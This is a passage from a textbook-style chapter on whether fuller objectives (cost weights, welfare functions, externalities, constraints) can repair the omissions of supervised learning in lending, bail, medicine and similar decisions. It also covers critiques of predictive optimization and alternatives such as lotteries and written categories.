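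That is a good objection to anyone who wants explanations to report a thought process accurately, but institutions demand reasons so that others can check them. The textbook chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require decision-makers to give reasons precisely because people are inscrutable, biased and prone to error. If the officer blames three late payments and the applicant proves that the bank recorded them by mistake, the officer has to reconsider or admit to having another reason.

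The same test works on a model and is easier to carry out. The lender can correct the three payments in the file, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. It can also look for other applicants with three late payments whom the model accepted. A loan officer might remember the first decision and defend it, but a fixed model's earlier decision has no effect on how it scores the corrected file.

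## Whether a fuller objective can repair the omissions

Most of the complaints about supervised learning so far have had the same form: the training objective leaves something out. An obvious answer is to put it in. The argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. If a lender's preferences are consistent, a single function can represent them. It gives every possible outcome a score, and better outcomes get higher scores.
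2. The lender can describe anything the loss function leaves out as part of an outcome. The outcome of a refusal can include the applicant's debts a year later, how other applicants react and the fact that nobody gave her a reason.
3. The lender should therefore write this function down and choose the decision rule with the highest expected score.

On this view, each omission is a fault in one particular objective, and the remedy is a better objective.

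The first premise has good mathematical support. Someone who can compare any two outcomes, and who never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can rank a finite list of outcomes and number them in order. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern added conditions about risk under which a person acts as if maximising the average of such scores. The argument is also hard to rebut by pointing to another omission, because that omission can be added to the objective as a new term.

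### Weighting mistakes by their cost

The most modest repair is to count worse mistakes more heavily. Suppose a hospital thinks that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as diagnosing it in someone who doesn't have it. After training, it can flag everyone whose predicted chance of pneumonia is above 1%, much as the lender turned its costs into a threshold. Or it can multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99 during training. Developers often weight the loss this way, reasonably assuming that a model will do better at a task if it trains on what people care about.

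Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that training on a weighted loss can backfire. They trained a neural network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, five times with a weighted loss and five times with an unweighted one. They then adjusted the unweighted networks' predictions by multiplying the odds of pneumonia by 99, which turns a 2% chance into 67%. The networks trained on the weighted loss had a higher average weighted loss than the adjusted ones, 0.805 against 0.749. Adjusting the predictions after training gave a lower weighted loss in all seven comparisons, which covered X-rays and everyday pictures, with improvements of 1.4% to 27%. The final classifications improved less, and in two of the comparisons they didn't improve at all.

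Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines which answer scores best given what the model has learned so far, and how much the score improves if the model learns more. Suppose a model gives all patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, when half of them have an 80% chance and the other half 20%. With the usual loss for such models (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer), learning to tell the two halves apart lowers the average loss by 0.19. With 99-to-1 weights, the best single prediction for all patients is 99%, and learning the difference only changes it to 99.7% for one half and 96% for the other. Even after rescaling the weights so that a 50% prediction has the same loss as before, learning the difference lowers the average loss by just 0.008. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, so the weighted loss pushes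 the model much less strongly to learn the difference.

The paper acknowledges that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so many of the probabilities were presumably close to 0, which makes the explanation less certain than the measured result. The costs also have to be included at some stage, since unadjusted predictions from unweighted training did worse than weighted training. For classifiers like these, a sensible default is to train for accuracy and apply the costs afterwards, though the decision-aware training described earlier shows that building the goal into training can sometimes help.

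Cost weights can't bring in anything else, because, as the first section noted, a loss function takes only a prediction and a label.

### Scoring welfare instead of accuracy

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose a larger change. They want developers to borrow the *welfare function* from economics, a formula that scores a state of affairs by adding up the benefits to individuals. Their version is

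welfare(π; w) = E(w(x) · u(x, y; π))

Here π is the decision rule, u is the benefit it brings to a person with features x and label y, and w is how much that person's benefit counts. If u is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, and w is 1 for everybody, the formula gives the share of correct predictions. A developer who trains for accuracy has therefore already adopted a welfare function in which everyone gains equally from a correct prediction and counts equally.

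Neither assumption suits the lender. Suppose 100 of its applicants need a loan to keep working, like the driver with the broken van, and a correct decision is worth $3,000 to each of them. For another 200 applicants, it is worth $500 each. One model is right about 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 200, an accuracy of 80%. A second model is right about 80 and 150, an accuracy of 77%. The second model produces $315,000 of benefit, compared with $270,000 for the first, even though it is less accurate.

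The lender can also measure how its decisions affect people instead of whether its predictions were correct. Suppose it has two equally large groups of applicants, one better off than the other, and is considering three lending rules. The table gives the average gain per applicant in dollars.

| Lending rule | Better-off group | Poorer group | Average | Smaller gain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
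| Largest total | 900 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Compromise | 600 | 300 | 450 | 300 | 424 |
| Equal gains | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |

The last three columns show welfare functions that Rosenfeld and Xu list, with each group treated as one person. The plain average favours the largest total. A function based only on the smallest gain, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, favours equal gains. The geometric mean (the square root of the two gains multiplied together) favours the compromise. Weights can also produce any of these choices. The largest total wins if a dollar for the poorer group counts as less than $1.50 for the better-off group, the compromise wins between $1.50 and $5, and equal gains win above $5.

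The formula is a better objective than accuracy because a lender that uses it has to state who gains and how much each gain counts. It is also more informative than a rule that requires only equality, which the lender could satisfy by giving nobody anything. But the benefit figures may be hard to get. Applicants know better than the lender how much they need a loan, and if need improves their chances, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Economists have designed auctions and other mechanisms to deal with such private information, though an auction would favour applicants who can afford to bid.

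The table also ignores everyone who didn't apply, such as relatives who end up covering a borrower's instalments. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, would add such people through the economic idea of an *externality*, an effect on someone outside the decision. The deployer then minimises

its own cost + γ · (harm to outsiders) − δ · (benefit to outsiders)

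where γ and δ are weights. They give the example of a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler. Queues get shorter, but people stop chatting, and collaboration suffers. Nokhiz and colleagues would have the company ask who is affected and how, and then decide whether to count the effect in its own planning or leave it to something like a tax or regulation. These are useful questions, but somebody has to notice the lost conversations before the formula can include them.

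### Effects that are hard to measure

Adding a term to the objective improves a decision only if someone can estimate the term. In Rosenfeld and Xu's basic formula, the benefit depends on the decision and on a label that the decision doesn't change, as in the umbrella problem. They acknowledge that most real decisions also affect outcomes, but mostly leave this for later work. The lender could add this effect to the formula as a potential outcome, but estimating it would still require the conditions discussed in the section on labels.

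Badly measured terms can make decisions worse. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a famous method for choosing the best mix of assets. When investors tried it, it did worse than human decisions, and worse than splitting the money equally, because it put too much money into the assets whose returns it had estimated least accurately.

The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose a loan is worth $500 to one kind of applicant, and the lender has enough data to know this. A loan is worth $400 to another kind, but the lender has few records of them, so its estimate is equally likely to be $100 or $700. If the lender chooses the applicants with the largest estimated benefit, half the time it will pick the wrong kind and overestimate their benefit by $300.

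Leaving a term out of an objective amounts to estimating it as zero, which is often a worse guess than a rough estimate. This supports using fuller objectives, and statisticians can reduce the error in uncertain estimates by pulling them towards the average. The argument is weaker for terms such as reported satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating people.

### Prohibitions and prices

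An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use this example to argue that fairness is partly about procedure and that no mathematical definition can fully capture it. She loses her job either way, so a function that scores only who has a job can't distinguish the two cases.

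The defender can include the reason for a decision in the description of the outcome, as the second premise allows, but the function then needs a score for it. Suppose the lender can earn at most $1 million and the function subtracts $2 million for every refusal based on race. The lender will never knowingly make such a refusal. But a one-in-a-million chance of making one lowers the expected score by only $2, so the lender will accept that chance for $3 of extra profit. A bigger penalty only increases the profit the lender needs before it accepts the risk, and an infinite one would stop it from doing any business, since every decision carries some risk. The function has therefore replaced a rule against these refusals with a tradeoff between risk and profit. This may not be a serious fault, since most people accept small risks of wronging someone.

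A *constraint* comes closer to a prohibition, because it removes some options entirely and the deployer picks the best of the rest. But Laufer and colleagues point out a weakness in constraints, which is that the best remaining option tends to be right at the limit. A property developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will usually build exactly that number. Laufer and colleagues also compare two ways to run a city's transport. A private company might maximise profit while meeting a promise to serve poor neighbourhoods, and a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both care about access and money, but residents could end up with very different services. Turning a value into the objective can also go too far, since a carmaker whose only objective was safety would never let its cars be driven.

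A ban on using race, then, works best as a constraint, because a lender that doesn't use race has complied fully and can do nothing more to comply. Helping poorer applicants works better as an objective, because a required minimum would give the lender no reason to exceed it.

Once outcomes can include anything, the argument for a fuller objective is also weaker than it seems. Laufer and colleagues observe that any decision solves some optimisation problem. For example, a lender that refuses everyone whose surname begins with M acts optimally if its objective awards a point for each such refusal. Knowing that a good decision rule maximises some function therefore doesn't help anyone find that function, and calling a rule optimal doesn't justify it unless the objective is justified too.

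### Disagreement about the weights

The first premise assumes consistent preferences, but most deployers are groups, and a group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three directors of the lender vote on the rules in the table. One prefers the largest total, then the compromise, then equal gains. Another prefers the compromise, then equal gains, then the largest total. The third prefers equal gains, then the largest total, then the compromise, because the compromise gives up money without achieving equality. Two of the three prefer the largest total to the compromise, two prefer the compromise to equal gains, and two prefer equal gains to the largest total. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no scoring function can represent them.

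A single director may not know how much weight she gives each value either. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) revives an argument that the political scientist Charles Lindblom made in 1959. Lindblom thought officials can't usefully rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, because how much of one they would give up for the other depends on the case. They find out what they value by choosing between specific policies. Machine learning, as developers usually practise it, requires someone to specify the values first.

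Lindblom's point suggests a different procedure more than it rules out having an objective. The lender could show its directors the three rules and ask which they want. A director who chooses the compromise is acting as if a dollar for the poorer group were worth between $1.50 and $5 for the other group. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest research on how to infer a welfare function from a policy in this way. That would also help outsiders check whether an institution is pursuing its stated goals.

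Some comparisons are also easier than they seem. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail does serious harm, and that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. Other methods might give different results, but Stevenson and Mayson attempted a comparison that most studies of bail algorithms omit.

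Other disputes are about which standard to apply, and no choice of weights will satisfy both sides. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool rates as high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it rates as low-risk. If it rates 75 of 100 people in one group as high-risk, it wrongly flags 30 of the 50 who don't reoffend, or 60%. If it rates 25 of 100 in the other group as high-risk, it wrongly flags 10 of 70, or 14%. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same thing for both can't wrongly flag them at equal rates. Selbst and colleagues say that mathematics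 can't settle which standard matters more, and that writing one into code takes a side in a political argument.

### Who sets the objective

The people who build a model often settle these questions without discussing them as matters of value. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of observing a corporate data science team, including its work on a car loan project. The team had to turn vague business goals into a variable that a model could predict. It chose that variable through negotiation, partly based on what data it had, and rarely with explicit ethical aims in mind. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but the history of using health costs as a label for medical need fits the same pattern.

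Passi and Barocas also discuss how some American universities set financial aid. A university could give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers a year's tuition. Or it could offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect the remaining $15,000 from each of them, which brings in $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts how much of a discount each applicant needs is very useful for the second option, and it may work perfectly. Anyone who objects is objecting to the university's goal, and a university that wants the money has no reason to add a term for poor students to the model's objective. Laufer and colleagues similarly imagine a company board deciding how to use its earnings, which might choose higher pay over dividends if it included union members.

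A better formula is therefore of little use unless someone has the authority to choose it. For a private lender, that might be a regulator. Rosenfeld and Xu use the economists' term *social planner* for whoever sets the weights, and say that designers should let planners carry out their policies instead of imposing the designers' own views. Public agencies can give this authority away by accident. Wang and colleagues note that a court system that buys a tool such as COMPAS hands part of its policymaking to a company.

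Narayanan wants institutions to develop a process that produces goals a computer can use, reflects a compromise between the people affected and lets the public see what was decided. Following Lindblom, he expects people will have to discuss goals while developers build and test models, so that they can see what each choice would do. Organ transplants show why such discussion matters, because allocation algorithms have favoured measurable benefits, such as years of life, over considerations like what patients deserve, apparently with little public debate.

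But public scrutiny has also stopped such a change. Wang and colleagues describe the LYFT score, a proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. This objective was fuller than accuracy, since it measured the benefit of a transplant. The proposal failed partly because its predictions were poor, with an AUC of 0.68. It also would have given patients whose kidneys failed younger a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. Public participation takes time, though, and the best-organised groups may have the most influence.

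### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further than asking for better objectives. They criticise the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and make a decision about that individual based on the prediction. They call this *predictive optimization*. The class excludes software that applies hand-written eligibility rules and models that imitate past human decisions, such as automatic essay graders.

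"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages, identifies 47 possible examples and examines eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study. The eight are used in bail, child welfare, hiring, college dropout, lending, suicide risk, health care and life insurance. Earlier sections covered five of the paper's seven objections: the gap between predictions and good decisions, poor proxies, unrepresentative training data, gaming, and the lack of an effective way to contest decisions. The other two are that standards of fairness conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, and that people's futures are hard to predict. In one study the paper cites, a simple model with two features predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool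 that predicts sepsis, but an outside study of the tool in use found 0.63.

Wang and colleagues report some evidence for each objection against each system, 56 combinations in all. In 34 of these the evidence is partial, meaning that it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. The evidence against the life-insurance tool is partial for all seven objections. They blame this on secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but secrecy is weak evidence that a particular tool has a particular flaw. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results can't show how common the flaws are among predictive systems.

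Wang and colleagues answer the argument for repair mainly by pointing to its cost. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and much of the efficiency comes from reusing old records and needing fewer staff. A lender that ran experiments, collected better labels, explained its refusals and heard appeals would meet several of the objections, but it would lose much of the saving that made the system attractive. Critics currently have to show that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead require the developer to show that it doesn't, by answering 27 questions before anyone uses it. The standard would depend on what is at stake. A court that jails people would have to justify far more than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, especially since a defendant can't choose a different court.

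Wang and colleagues softened the wording of their thesis over time. In the abstract of a 2022 draft, they wrote that the problems of predictive optimization "render it presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote that these problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". That phrase was already in the body of a 2023 draft, and both abstracts put the burden of proof on developers. On their project website, they still call such systems illegitimate by default. The newer wording is easier to test, because a researcher can check whether a tool is as accurate, fair and efficient as its developer claims without first deciding what makes the use of power legitimate. All four also contributed to the *Bridging* paper by Liu and colleagues, which describes how to design such systems more carefully, so they evidently don't reject every use of prediction.

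### Human judgment, written rules and lotteries

Defenders can reply that an institution without a model still has to make decisions. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and a judge doesn't have to say exactly what she is trying to achieve. Written rules have problems too. Wang and colleagues discuss work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how governments decide who gets help. The goals are often vague, officials rarely test whether the rules work, and an interest group may get its own category added. The rules also tend to be crude, treating a household just below an income limit quite differently from one just above it. A model at least has a stated target that others can criticise, and the New York bail study suggests that an algorithm's ranking could do considerably better than judges.

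The strength of this reply depends on what the model is compared with. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of tasks, simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. They also cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. So a complex model may offer little advantage over a good written rule, even where it would improve on a judge's intuition.

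The defenders seem right that the burden of proof should be comparative. If only the developer of a new system has to justify anything, an institution can keep a worse practice just because it is old. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its problems without causing other serious harm.

The proposed alternatives include repairing particular flaws, for example by estimating the effects of decisions or using a model that people can understand. An institution can also change what makes selection necessary, perhaps by expanding a service until everyone eligible can have it. Where that isn't possible, it can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lender with money for 100 loans and 200 acceptable applicants could draw lots, which would also give it repayment records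 that don't depend on an officer's opinion. Lotteries are harder to defend for bail, where similar defendants have a strong claim to equal treatment.

The fourth option is to return to written categories, perhaps using predictions to help draw them. Wang and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines in the US when doses were scarce. Officials used categories such as older people, health workers, other essential workers and people with weak immune systems, though they could have ranked people by their predicted risk of death. Age stood in for risk, but health workers also came early because they had put themselves in danger for others. People could understand the order and plan around it, and states could change it as supplies changed.

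Allocating vaccines by these categories may have led to many more deaths. Narayanan cites a study which argued that vaccinating the most socially active people before the oldest would have saved far more lives. He adds that such a policy might reward risky behaviour and neglect a duty to protect the frail. Officials could give those reasons for rejecting it, and the public could dispute them, because the categories were simple enough to remember.
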